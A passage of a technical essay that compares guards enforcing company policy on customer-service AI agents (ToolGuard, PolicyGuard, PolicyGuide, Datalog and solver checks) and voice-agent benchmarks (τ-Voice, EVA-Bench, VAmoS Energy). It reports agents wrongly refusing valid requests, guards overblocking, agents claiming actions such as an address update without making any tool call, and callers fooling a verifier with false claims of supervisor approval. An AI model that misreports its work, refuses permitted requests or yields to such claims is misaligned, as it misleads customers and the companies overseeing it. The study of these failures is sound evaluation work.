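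If Woolworths is right, the flow worked as its author intended, and the fault was in the script. The lines contain no abuse, and a filter for things a model makes up isn't designed to check text that an employee supplied. A joke that once seemed charming probably sounded different in 2026, when callers had learned to hear odd personal remarks as a malfunction. It also came during an identity check, when the caller wanted to get on with an order. One customer complained mainly about the wasted time.

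Fixed wording is still the safest way to state a fee or a refund deadline, but a bad line reaches every caller who triggers it until it is removed. Someone can find and delete the line, as Woolworths did, and a company can catch bad lines sooner by giving each one a named owner and a review date. Before any caller hears the script, the company can also run its usual checks on all of it, which adds no delay to calls, and have someone listen to each line at the point in the conversation where it plays.

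## PolicyGuard and ToolGuard: checking an action before it is carried out

An agent that doesn't follow a script can request a booking or a refund before taking the steps the policy requires. The company's software can still refuse to run that request, and researchers have built several automatic checks that run before the request is carried out. The checks differ mainly in whether they use the request alone, the company's records or the whole conversation.

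### The simulated airline and pass^k

Researchers often compare these checks on the airline part of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to cancel a trip, and the agent replies in text. After the conversation, a program compares the airline's database with the state that correct handling would have produced. Some tasks also set conditions on what the agent says. The airline part has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026, *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*). In 24 of the tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, and the agent should refuse. In the other 26, the agent should make a change, but only after the necessary steps.

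An agent that gets a task right once may get it wrong the next time, so the main measure is pass^k, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly in all of k attempts. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The score is the average over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in three attempts out of four, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the task adds 3/6 to the average for pass^2. It adds nothing for pass^4.

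An agent with a 90% chance of success on each of four independent attempts has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of succeeding in all four. In practice, agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) found that GPT-5.4 with no guard succeeded in 64% of single attempts. Its pass^4, the chance of succeeding in all four attempts at a task, was 46%, compared with the 17% expected if all tasks were equally hard and all attempts independent.

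### One booking and three kinds of check

Suppose a customer asks this airline for a flight. The agent finds one, lists the details and gets a clear yes, but it never mentions travel insurance, which the policy requires it to offer. It then calls the booking tool with the flight, the passenger, the payment card and `insurance="no"`.

ToolGuard, from IBM Research, checks each tool call with ordinary program code. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model writes that code before the agent is deployed. The model works out which rules apply to which tool and writes examples that obey or break each rule. It turns the examples into tests, writes a Python function for each tool, and revises each function until it passes the tests or the attempts run out. An expert can review the list of rules and the code.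 During a conversation, the function runs just before the tool does. If it finds a violation, the agent gets an explanation and has to change its plan.

For this booking, the function can confirm that there are no more than five passengers and that the card is in the customer's profile. But "no" is a valid entry for insurance whether the customer declined it or was never told about it, so the booking goes through. ToolGuard's original design lets the function use the chat history, which might have revealed the problem, but according to Kang and colleagues, the functions they tested had no access to it.

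The code can also be wrong. Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests by hand, and the best model's functions passed an average of 82% per tool when a person had matched the rules to the tools, and 75% when a model had. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a rival system, objects that passing the generated tests proves nothing about cases those tests leave out.

The Solver-Aided system of Winston and colleagues translates the policy into logical formulas. A language model reads the conversation and fills in the relevant facts, such as `insurance_offered = false`. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then tests those facts against the formulas. If the policy requires an offer of insurance for a booking, the conditions conflict and the system blocks the booking. The agent receives the conflicting conditions as an explanation and can revise its plan up to three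 times.

The solver can reach the wrong decision if the facts it starts from are wrong or incomplete. If the language model wrongly wrote `insurance_offered = true`, the solver would approve the booking. It might also approve the booking if the model left that fact out, because the solver only checks whether some set of values satisfies the rules.

The translation can go wrong too. When Winston and colleagues used Amazon's automated reasoning tool to write the formulas, one formula allowed cancellation within 24 hours of booking without forbidding it later. A person would take this to mean "only within 24 hours", but a solver won't apply that limit unless the formula includes it. The researchers had to review and correct the formulas by hand.

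PCAS, which its developers now call FORGE, records every message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events each one may depend on (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026, *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*). A rule engine then checks whether that history permits the action, using rules written in Datalog, a simple logical language. One airline rule blocks a booking with checked bags if the customer never asked for any.

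A similar rule could stop the booking without insurance, because no earlier message mentions insurance. But Kang and colleagues report that the published airline rules detect such mentions by searching for keywords. A search for "insurance" would miss the offer "Would you like cover in case you have to cancel?" and would wrongly count "You can't add insurance later" as an offer.

PolicyGuard leaves the decision to a second language model, the verifier. Whenever the agent tries to change the database, the verifier receives the proposed call, the conversation, the full policy and a checklist for that tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. Here it would block the booking and tell the agent to offer insurance at $30 per passenger. If the customer declines, the agent sends the same call again, and the verifier should now pass it.

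The same call violated policy the first time and was correct the second, so a check that examines only the call must get one of them wrong.

### How much of the policy code can check

Kang and colleagues divided the airline policy into 43 requirements. They judged that a program could check 14 of them, such as the limit of five passengers, from the tool call's arguments (the values the agent fills in) and simple arithmetic. The other 29 (67%) depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup. These include all five cancellation rules, because the agent has to know why the customer wants to cancel and whether the trip has already begun.

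Code can still check ten of the 29 requirements. By the researchers' own classification, these need only a lookup, such as whether a payment card is on file or whether the customer has already flown part of the trip, and ToolGuard's functions can make such lookups themselves. The other 19, or 44% of the policy's requirements, depend at least partly on what somebody said, and only these need something that can interpret a conversation. At the shoe shop, code could enforce the 30-day limit from the delivery record, but not a rule that the agent must explain store credit before the customer accepts it.

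### What PolicyGuard and ToolGuard changed

Kang and colleagues ran every airline task four times with each of three agents. The verifier was always the same model as the agent, so no agent was checked by a stronger model. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

| Agent | Guard | Required refusals (of 24) | Required actions (of 26) | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
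| GPT-5.4 | None | 18 | 5 | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 24 | 6 | 60% |

With PolicyGuard, all three agents handled every forbidden request correctly in every attempt. It did little to improve performance on tasks that required an action. For the three agents combined, the improvements in refusals and overall score are statistically significant, but the change on tasks that required an action is not.

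ToolGuard improved refusals too, but Claude then completed only 5 required actions instead of 13. The guard blocked between 71% and 79% of the agents' attempts to change the database, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard. Kang and colleagues also found that ToolGuard's fixed error messages often led agents to retry blindly, whereas PolicyGuard's messages named the missing step.

Zwerdling and colleagues had reported much better results for ToolGuard. In their test, it raised the rate of success on a single attempt from 45% to 68.5%, and the rate of success on all ten of ten attempts from 23% to 50%. But they used only 22 tasks, all with requests that broke the policy. Blocking too much does little to lower the score on such tasks, so their test could hardly reveal the overblocking that lowered Claude's score.

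Kang and colleagues tested how much the conversation matters by removing it from the verifier's input, leaving only the policy, the tool calls and the results. This experiment used GPT-5.4 and a version of PolicyGuard without checklists. The agent succeeded in 26% of its attempts at the required actions when the verifier received the conversation, but failed all 104 attempts when it didn't, because the verifier had no evidence that the customer had agreed to anything. Removing the conversation raised success on refusals from 96% to 99%.

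PolicyGuard clearly depends on access to the conversation, but this experiment is weak evidence against other guards that work without it. The verifier was instructed to treat any step without evidence as not done, so without the conversation it was almost certain to block everything. ToolGuard didn't have access to the conversation either, and agents using it still completed some actions.

The 26% is also lower than the same agent's success rate with no guard, which was 43% in those attempts, according to *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), the researchers' follow-up paper. With the checklists, the rate was 44%. A company that simply gives its policy to a second model and asks for a verdict may therefore get an agent that completes fewer legitimate requests.

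A separate verifier improved results more than having the agent check itself. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own action against the same policy and checklist, its pass^4 rose from 46% to 50%, compared with 58% under PolicyGuard. The researchers tried this with only one model.

### Better results for rules and code

Other experiments are more favourable to fixed rules. Palumbo and colleagues tested their rule engine on the same 50 airline tasks with different models. Pass^4 rose from 64% to 72% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 34% to 62% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 76% to 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median check took less than a millisecond. Their rules covered the conversation as well as the tool call, which may help explain why their engine did better than ToolGuard.

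Winston and colleagues had more modest results with GPT-4.1. The solver reduced the share of the agent's database changes that were invalid from about half to 29%. But the agent also made fewer correct changes, so overall success improved only slightly. The agent did become more consistent, with its success rate falling by 26% between pass^1 and pass^4, compared with 40% without the solver.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that fixed checks before a tool runs significantly improved task success. Such checks are well suited to preventing a failure the paper describes, in which a tool accepts any properly formed request, the agent makes a forbidden change, and the conversation still looks successful.

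How much blocking lowers task success depends partly on what the agent is told about the block. *LEANGUARD* (2026) writes policies in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. On τ²-bench, agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without this guard, and none of the 1,702 calls it stopped took effect. When the agent received feedback about a block, task success went from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. A refusal without feedback lowered it to 68.9%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The refund software at the shoe shop should therefore return something like "delivered 38 days ago, refund limit is 30" instead of just "denied".

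A rule engine's guarantee covers only the rules written into it. Palumbo and colleagues note that if the formal version of a policy leaves out a condition, the engine can't recover it. PolicyGuard's verifier reads the original policy, so it might detect the missing condition, but it provides no guarantee.

### PolicyGuide and the steps before the action

For some procedures, a check on the final action comes too late. τ²-bench also includes a phone company, whose agent sometimes has to take payment for an overdue bill. The agent must check that the bill is overdue, send a payment request, tell the customer to look for it, take the money only after the customer accepts, and confirm that the bill is paid before telling the customer so. PolicyGuard can block a payment that comes too early, but it can't make the agent confirm the payment afterwards. In the troubleshooting tasks, customers change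 settings on their own phones, so the agent may never make a tool call that PolicyGuard would check.

PolicyGuide, published by the PolicyGuard team in August 2026, addresses this problem. A language model first turns the policy into a chart of steps and branches. Before the agent answers each customer message, a verifier compares the conversation with the chart, finds the first unfinished step and sends the agent an instruction. Ordinary code stores the position in the chart for each of the customer's requests, so an interruption doesn't erase it.

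Unlike a scripted flow, PolicyGuide mostly advises the agent. It blocks the first unauthorised database change after each customer message, but if the agent ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call, the change goes through.

Kang and colleagues compared the two systems using GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. The table gives pass^4.

| Part of τ²-bench | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
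|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Phone company | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The differences between PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide in the airline and retail tasks could easily be chance. In the airline tasks, PolicyGuide completed nine required actions to PolicyGuard's five, but made two fewer refusals. The gain at the phone company is far too large to be chance, and it fits the policies, since more than half of the phone company's requirements depend on doing steps in order, compared with under 5% of the airline's and the retailer's.

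Giving the agent the chart without the verifier was less effective. On 40 of the phone company's tasks, putting the chart in the agent's prompt raised pass^4 from 25% to 32.5%, while the full system raised it to 67.5%. On 40 retail tasks, the chart alone lowered pass^4 from 57.5% to 35%.

Other companies may not see such a large gain, because PolicyGuide may mostly have made up for weaknesses that a better agent doesn't have. The unguarded agent in the PolicyGuide experiment succeeded in only 38% of single attempts. Palumbo and colleagues left out the phone company's tasks because the best agents on the public leaderboard already passed more than 98% of them.

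The scoring also doesn't measure much of what PolicyGuide is for, because an agent can skip a required step and still leave the database in the right state. Kang and colleagues therefore checked 160 phone-company conversations per system for both the right result and every required step in the right order. The share that met both conditions was 17.5% with no guard, 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide.

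*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) cites findings that the original τ-bench contained flawed and ambiguous tasks, some of which are corrected in a newer version, τ³-bench. Some of the failures in these experiments may therefore be due to flawed tasks. Comparing two guards on the same tasks gives more reliable evidence than either guard's absolute score.

### Mistakes by the verifier

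A verifier can misjudge a conversation, just as an agent can. Kang and colleagues describe a customer who said, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead." Gemini's verifier blocked the change because the answer wasn't exactly the word "yes". The agent completed that task in all four attempts without a guard, but only once with PolicyGuard.

In another task, Claude's verifier accepted the agent's claim that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 charge. The airline's software rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low, so the mistake caused no harm. A company should keep the checks in its own software even after adding a verifier.

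The checklists contained mistakes too. The model that wrote them set a limit of three free bags for some customers when the policy allowed four, and left out the rule against changing cabin partway through a trip. A person can find such errors by comparing a checklist with the policy, which is easier than predicting how a verifier will interpret a conversation.

Customers can also mislead the verifier. When the simulated customers claimed that a supervisor had already approved their requests, PolicyGuard's pass^4 on the refusal tasks fell from 100% to 87.5%, while the unguarded agent's stayed at 75%. The verifier is instructed to trust tool results over customers' claims, which evidently helped, but some callers would still persuade it to allow actions that violate policy. A fixed limit in code is a safer way to block refunds above a certain amount.

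### Using these checks on a phone call

PolicyGuard is slow for a live call. Checks that passed took a median of 7.9 seconds with GPT-5.4, 11.3 with Claude and 19.2 with Gemini, well beyond the roughly four seconds that people tolerate. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as verifier, the median fell to 2.6 seconds, but pass^4 also fell, from 58% to 52%.

The delay is less damaging than it seems from these figures, because the verifier runs only when the agent tries to change something, on average between one and two times per conversation. Callers expect a short wait at that point. The agent could say, "Let me check everything before I book it", which remains true even if the verifier blocks the booking. A developer could also run most of the checklist while the agent reads out the details, leaving only the caller's answer to check.

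PolicyGuide would be much harder to use on phone calls, because it runs before every reply. With about seven checks, the average retail conversation went from 35 seconds to 194 seconds. If the checks account for all the extra time, each one took more than 20 seconds. A company could still use PolicyGuide in text chat, or after calls to find out which steps its voice agent tends to skip.

All these experiments used text, so the verifier always had the customer's exact words. On a phone call it would have only a transcript, which may contain misheard order numbers or questions the caller never heard. A scripted flow that records the caller's answer is more reliable for the few actions that need consent.

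Like the price ceiling in the freight test, PolicyGuard doesn't control what the agent says. Kang and colleagues note that it wouldn't stop an agent from promising a refund without calling a tool. It doesn't check lookups either, so an agent could open another customer's order and read it aloud. The shoe shop would therefore have to enforce its identity check in the software that retrieves orders as well as in the software that issues refunds.

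Checks on individual tool calls can't help when the agent wrongly refuses to act, a limit that Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge for ToolGuard. If a customer returns boots after ten days and the agent wrongly tells her she is too late, it never calls the refund tool, so the guard has nothing to check. A company can find such cases only by reviewing conversations in which the agent refused a request, or by making it easy for the customer to reach a person.

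## τ-Voice, EVA-Bench and VAmoS Energy: following company policy over the phone

Researchers tested PolicyGuard, ToolGuard and competing systems on typed conversations. Three experiments from 2026 instead tested agents on simulated phone calls, with software playing the caller. The agents had the company's policy in their prompts and a set of tools, but no separate verifier, so the results show how well voice agents follow policy without one.

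### The same tasks by text and by voice

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service test that PolicyGuard's developers also used. Of these tasks, 114 involve an online shop, 114 a phone company and 50 an airline. The policies, tools and scoring match the text version, so voice and text scores can be compared directly.

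GPT-4.1 wrote the caller's lines and a synthetic voice spoke them. The caller gave few details unless the agent asked, and spelled out names and email addresses on request. The software exchanged the two sides' audio in slices of a fifth of a second, so both could talk at once.

In the clean condition, the caller had an American accent and never interrupted, and the audio was telephone quality with no background noise. The realistic condition used four callers with strong accents and one in her eighties. It also added background chatter or traffic, a dog bark or car horn about once a minute, dropouts, coughs, interruptions, murmurs of "mm-hmm", and remarks to someone else in the room, such as "hold on".

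| Voice agent | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Voice Agent | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 49% | 35% |
| Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | 31% | 26% |

GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks by text, while the best voice agent completed 51% in clean audio. GPT-5 reasons before it replies, which these voice agents had little time to do. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason first, completed 54%. Much of the gap between GPT-5 and the best voice agent may therefore come from the lack of reasoning rather than from mishearing.

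The results differ by company. At the phone company, xAI's voice agent completed 58% of tasks, compared with 34% for GPT-4.1 working by text. At the shop, where agents have to take down names, email addresses and order numbers, GPT-4.1 completed 76% and the three voice agents completed between 45% and 71%.

### Accents, noise and interruptions

Ray and colleagues added the parts of the realistic condition to the shop's clean calls one at a time to see which part hurt performance.

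| Added to clean calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise and a poor line | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Accented and elderly callers | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions, murmurs, coughs and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| Everything | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Switching to accented callers did the most harm on average, but the effect varied widely. xAI's agent lost 18 points, OpenAI's 11 and Google's one. Two of xAI's other results look odd, because its agent did slightly better when callers interrupted, and better with every difficulty at once than with accented callers alone. With 114 tasks, chance can easily move a score by about five points, so the small differences in this table mean little, but the 18-point loss is less likely to be due to chance.

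The test shows that an agent can serve some callers much worse than others, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference is due to accent. Ray and colleagues' instructions for the Bengali caller's voice also asked for slow, distracted speech that seemed to come from far away, and two of the other accented callers were hurried and annoyed. Bogavelli and colleagues criticise the test for changing accent and personality together. All the voices were also synthetic, and Ray and colleagues call their accent results indicative.

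The agents also differed in turn-taking during the realistic calls. OpenAI's agent almost always answered when it should and stopped when a caller interrupted, but it correctly ignored murmurs, coughs and asides only 6% of the time. The other two did so a little over half the time. xAI's agent started talking before the caller had finished about 84 times in every 100 turns, and Google's was the least reliable at answering and at stopping when interrupted. Reacting to every "mm-hmm" is especially risky when a rule requires consent, as the freight-negotiation calls showed.

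### Why the calls failed

Two people then examined 91 failed calls. Of these, 43 involved tasks that text models could do but most voice agents couldn't, even with clean audio. The other 48 involved tasks that most voice agents had completed with clean audio but failed with realistic audio.

| First serious error | Failed in clean audio | Failed only in realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | 13 | 16 |
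| The agent misheard | 10 | 16 |
| The agent made something up | 6 | 6 |
| The agent stopped responding or ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| The simulated caller | 9 | 5 |

Verification was the most common obstacle in both groups. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter, and they couldn't continue the task until those details were right. Some agents stopped responding after several failed attempts.

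One agent told a caller "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call, much as Facebook's support agent had made up a ticket. Other agents completed one part of a request and omitted the rest.

Ray and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that text models could do. On harder tasks, a larger share of the failures would probably come from reasoning.

### Scores for newer models

Voice agents have improved quickly since then. In an update titled *𝜏-voice*, Sierra, the company behind the test, reports that the best score in realistic audio rose from 30% for a model from August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. Sierra credits the last jump of 29 points to a voice model that reasons before it speaks, which supports the idea that a lack of reasoning had limited earlier models.

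By November 2026, the top scores were 79.9% for Phonic 1, 74.5% for GPT-Live backed by OpenAI's Astra model, and 71.6% for Grok Voice 3.0. These scores come from the Chinese edition of Artificial Analysis' speech-to-speech leaderboard, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live scored 30.1% normally and 68.6% with extended thinking. Extended thinking delayed the start of its answer by less than a fifth of a second on a separate set of reasoning questions.

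Those scores can't be compared with Sierra's 67%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, version 2.0 of the test has only 150 tasks and uses a different simulated caller. That caller speaks in one of two voices, so the higher scores aren't evidence that agents now treat accented callers better. The top-scoring agent still fails about one task in five.

### When the database is right and the call is wrong

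Checking the database won't catch every error in a call. Suppose the shoe shop's agent correctly gives the customer $120 in store credit, but reads out the wrong code for it or wrongly says it expires in a week. The shop's record is right, but the customer can't use her credit or thinks she has lost it.

EVA-Bench, which Bogavelli and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow published in May 2026, was designed to catch such errors. It has 213 scenarios on three lines, for airline passengers, healthcare staff with questions for human resources, and employees who need IT support. Twelve systems handled each scenario five times in clean audio. A call passes on accuracy only if

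task completion = 1 and faithfulness ≥ 0.5 and speech fidelity ≥ 0.95

Task completion is 1 if the final database is exactly right and 0 otherwise.

To score faithfulness, a language model judges whether the agent stuck to its instructions, the policy, its tool results and what the caller said. An agent fails if, for example, it misstates a fee or skips a confirmation the policy requires.

An audio model judges speech fidelity, meaning whether the agent pronounced the important details correctly. In a cascade, it compares the audio with the text the agent was supposed to speak. A speech-to-speech model has no such text, so the judge compares the codes, dates and amounts in the audio with those in the caller's words and the tool results. Most errors were in strings of letters and digits. Callers can't tell when one character in a confirmation code is wrong, though they usually notice a garbled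 sentence.

The table gives results for five of the twelve systems. Each cascade's name includes its language model.

| System | Task completed | Passed on accuracy | Passed at least once in five | Passed all five (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade with GPT-5.4 | 60.9% | 50.4% | 80.9% | 21.7% |
| Cascade with Gemini 3 Flash | 73.6% | 49.0% | 73.0% | 26.9% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 (speech-to-speech) | 73.9% | 46.7% | 71.0% | 28.3% |
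| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (speech-to-speech) | 47.3% | 29.2% | 55.2% | 13.2% |
| Cascade with GPT-5.4 mini | 46.5% | 21.0% | 44.8% | 6.2% |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed the most tasks, but 37% of its completed calls failed one of the other two checks, faithfulness and speech fidelity. The cascade with GPT-5.4 completed fewer tasks, but only 17% of its completed calls failed one of those checks, which put it narrowly ahead on accuracy. Its advantage came from faithfulness, since both systems scored about 99% for speech fidelity. A company that chose by completed tasks alone would pick the agent that more often reaches the right result by breaking a rule or misinforming the caller.

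However, the judge assesses a cascade's language model on the transcript it received, and a speech-to-speech model on what the caller meant. A cascade that follows a misheard request can therefore still count as faithful. This is reasonable for finding out which component is at fault, but it makes the faithfulness scores a poor basis for comparing the two designs.

### Best performance and consistent performance

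The last two columns of the table show how much an agent's results vary when it repeats the same scenario. The cascade with GPT-5.4 passed 81% of scenarios at least once in five attempts, but its chance of passing all five was 22%. The median gap between these two figures across the twelve systems was 44 percentage points. One perfect demonstration on a difficult call is therefore weak evidence that the agent will handle the next such call.

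The figures for passing all five attempts are also fairly generous, because Bogavelli and colleagues raise each scenario's success rate to the fifth power. A scenario the agent passed four times in five counts as 0.8⁵, or 33%, while the usual pass^k formula would count it as zero.

An analysis of several systems found that scores varied mostly because of differences between repeated calls, and less because of scenario difficulty or inconsistent judging. These differences accounted for 40% to 80% of the variation in judges' scores, depending on the measure and the model. The simulated caller words things slightly differently each time, and one misheard character early on can ruin the rest of the call.

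### Cascades against speech-to-speech models

Bogavelli and colleagues also scored each call on the caller's experience. To pass, a call needed good timing, steady progress and short replies. No system had a pass rate above 50% on both accuracy and experience. GPT-Realtime-1.5 came closest, passing 47% of its calls on accuracy and 57% on experience.

Timing explained nearly all the difference between designs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the speech-to-speech models scored 0.82 or 0.83 for turn-taking, and the cascades scored between 0.28 and 0.58. When they had to call a tool, the three most accurate cascades took more than five seconds on average to reply, longer than the four seconds or so that people tolerate. Two faster cascades replied in under 2.7 seconds but completed fewer tasks. The systems ran on default settings, without common ways of saving time such as speaking a short phrase before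 a tool call, so a developer could probably narrow the gap.

An agent can also score well for conversation and still be useless. Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUPLEXWORLD* that an agent that never acts would score almost perfectly for ignoring irrelevant sounds and fairly well for turn-taking. In their test of five speech-to-speech systems, a measure of agents doing too little strongly predicted failure.

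Difficult audio hurt cascades more than speech-to-speech models. The share of tasks cascades completed fell by 10 points on average with a French-accented caller, and by 19 with the accent and coffee-shop noise together. The speech-to-speech models lost no significant accuracy with the accent and less than 5 points on average with both. In τ-Voice, however, xAI's speech-to-speech agent lost 18 points with accented callers. The two findings can both be right, because EVA-Bench used a single French-accented voice and did not include xAI. Taking in audio directly doesn't guarantee that an agent will understand an accent, so a company has to test its chosen model with voices like its customers'.

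The main weakness of cascades was probably transcription. Cascades that transcribed names, codes and dates more accurately also tended to complete more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93, but only seven cascades were compared, and those with better speech recognition may also have had better language models. Many cascades also failed to respond to very short answers or spelled-out letters, which callers give during verification.

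Speech-to-speech models broke policy in a larger share of calls, by about 25 percentage points. Bogavelli and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference may be an artefact, because an agent that gets stuck at verification has fewer opportunities to break later rules.

### VAmoS Energy: several requests in one call

τ-Voice and EVA-Bench check the caller's identity as one step among many. A third experiment makes identity a locked gate and then asks for several things at once. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, describe VAmoS Energy, a simulated billing line for a household electricity company. They work for Veris AI, which developed the simulation platform it runs on.

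Each caller has two to four requests, such as questioning a bill, making a payment and switching to paperless billing. The agent has 16 tools connected to realistic billing and loan software. Its policy is based on Pennsylvania's rules for household utilities, with some invented additions. The agent must quote a payment plan before setting it up, refuse a plan that lasts only one month, and read the customer's email address aloud before turning on paperless billing. If a customer promises to pay next week, the agent must not record a payment.

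Fourteen systems attempted 100 tasks three times each in September 2026. Meyer and colleagues excluded 402 faulty calls and found that the systems completed between 17.3% and 44.7% of the tasks. The table shows six of the systems.

| System | Calls completed | Median wait for a reply | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice | 44.7% | 2.6 s | $0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 40.1% | 1.7 s | $0.19 |
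| GPT-Live | 39.2% | 1.6 s | $0.19 |
| ElevenLabs with GPT-4.1 mini | 36.4% | 2.2 s | $0.27 |
| LiveKit with GPT-4.1 mini | 29.4% | 3.0 s | $0.08 |
| Pipecat with GPT-4.1 mini | 17.3% | 2.0 s | $0.11 |

The last three systems used the same language model, prompt and tools, yet the best completed twice as many calls as the worst. LiveKit and Pipecat also had the same speech recogniser and synthesiser, so the difference between them comes from other details, such as turn detection. The top three systems are too close to rank with confidence.

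These rates are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail on an ordinary billing call, because Meyer and colleagues picked combinations of requests that had been difficult for an earlier agent. That agent had succeeded with 94 of 112 single requests. In the main test, the fourteen systems together completed 56.3% of calls with two requests, 34.9% with three and 23.8% with four. If every request in a call had an equal and independent chance of success, that chance would be 75%, 70% and 70% respectively. Long calls therefore seem to fail mainly because they contain more requests, each of which can fail.

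### The gate and the account changes

Before any account tool will work, the agent must submit the caller's account number, full name and one more detail, such as the amount of the last bill. If something doesn't match, the verification tool returns only the number of attempts left, not which detail was wrong. The tool locks after three failures. Once the details match, later tools use that account, so the agent can't access another by supplying a different number. Program code enforces all these rules, regardless of what the caller says.

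The agents respected this gate in 99.0% of calls, meaning they used no account tool and disclosed no private information before verification. They made exactly the right changes to the account, with the right values and in the right order, in only 54.8% of calls. In 44.4%, the agent respected the gate but then got the account changes wrong or never made them.

The 99.0% measures how often the agents avoided breaking the rule, not how often they successfully verified callers. An agent that mishears an account number three times, locks the tool and apologises still passes, because it has revealed nothing. An agent that never tried to verify anybody would pass too. Meyer and colleagues don't report how many genuine callers got through.

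In 1,027 of the 4,200 calls, about a quarter, the caller passed the check only because the tool accepts a name that sounds like the one on the account. It compares names using Soundex, an old method that keeps the first letter and ignores some differences in spelling, so it still rejects "Kamila" for "Camila". This leniency seems sensible, since speech recognition often misspells names and the account number and another detail must also match.

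The test also has no requests from impostors. To know whether its verification works, a company would have to count both the genuine callers it turns away and the impostors it lets in.

Code can enforce the gate so well because the same rule applies to every call and the software only has to refuse. Account changes are harder to check because the right change depends on what the caller asked for, what the agent explained and what is already on the account. Refusing also doesn't help when the agent leaves out a step. Agents sometimes forgot an action the caller had confirmed because the caller had moved on to the next request. PolicyGuide was designed for such failures, but its checks are too slow for a phone call. It would be simpler for ordinary code to keep a list of confirmed actions and stop the agent from ending the call until it has carried out each one or explained why it can't.

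Every system failed the same three tasks, in which the customer had paid the latest bill but had an overdue instalment on a payment plan. The general account tool reports only unpaid bills, so it returned zero, and the agents told the caller that nothing was overdue instead of looking up the plan. That answer would have passed a grounding check against the tool result. The developer could prevent the mistake by renaming the tool's field or including overdue instalments in it, which is easier than teaching every agent not to rely on a zero.

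### A television in the background

Meyer and colleagues also played street noise, café chatter or a television behind some of the callers. Together, the fourteen systems completed 38.7% of calls with no background sound, 41.4% with street noise, 27.4% with café chatter and 8.6% with the television. Nine of the systems completed fewer than 5% of the television calls.

Loudness doesn't explain this, because all three sounds played at the same low level, 0.3% of a reference level for the energy of speech, and the street noise did no harm. The television was playing a technology news programme with clear speech. Agents treated it as the caller's voice, answering it or stopping mid-reply as if interrupted.

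Some of the failures were avoidable. The connection to OpenAI's Realtime models ran without noise reduction, and the connection to the voice platform Vapi had it switched off. A company could do better with software that isolates the nearest voice, but it should test that software against a television or radio, not only traffic noise. The fault also weakens any rule that depends on what the caller said. If someone on television says "yes" just after the agent quotes a fee, the agent could record consent that the caller never gave.

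### Callers who wrongly believed they had succeeded

The simulated caller declared its goal met in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those (54.2%) had failed. It could hear the agent say "your payment is recorded", but it couldn't check whether the agent had recorded the right amount or anything at all. Some of these calls failed for smaller reasons, such as an omitted figure, so the share of callers left with a wrong account is lower. OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation* also warns developers that a natural-sounding confirmation doesn't prove that the agent completed the action.

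Tests with people also show that callers don't always prefer the agent that completes the most tasks. For its *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, Artificial Analysis (2026) has participants complete the same task with two unnamed voice agents and choose the one they prefer. The most preferred model in August completed 74.6% of tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed the most, 94.7%, but was well down the preference ranking.

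A satisfaction survey at the end of a call is therefore poor evidence that an agent follows policy. A written confirmation would help more if the billing software generates it from the account record rather than the conversation. The customer could then see that the agent had recorded $65 instead of $650, or had recorded nothing.

### How far to trust a simulated caller

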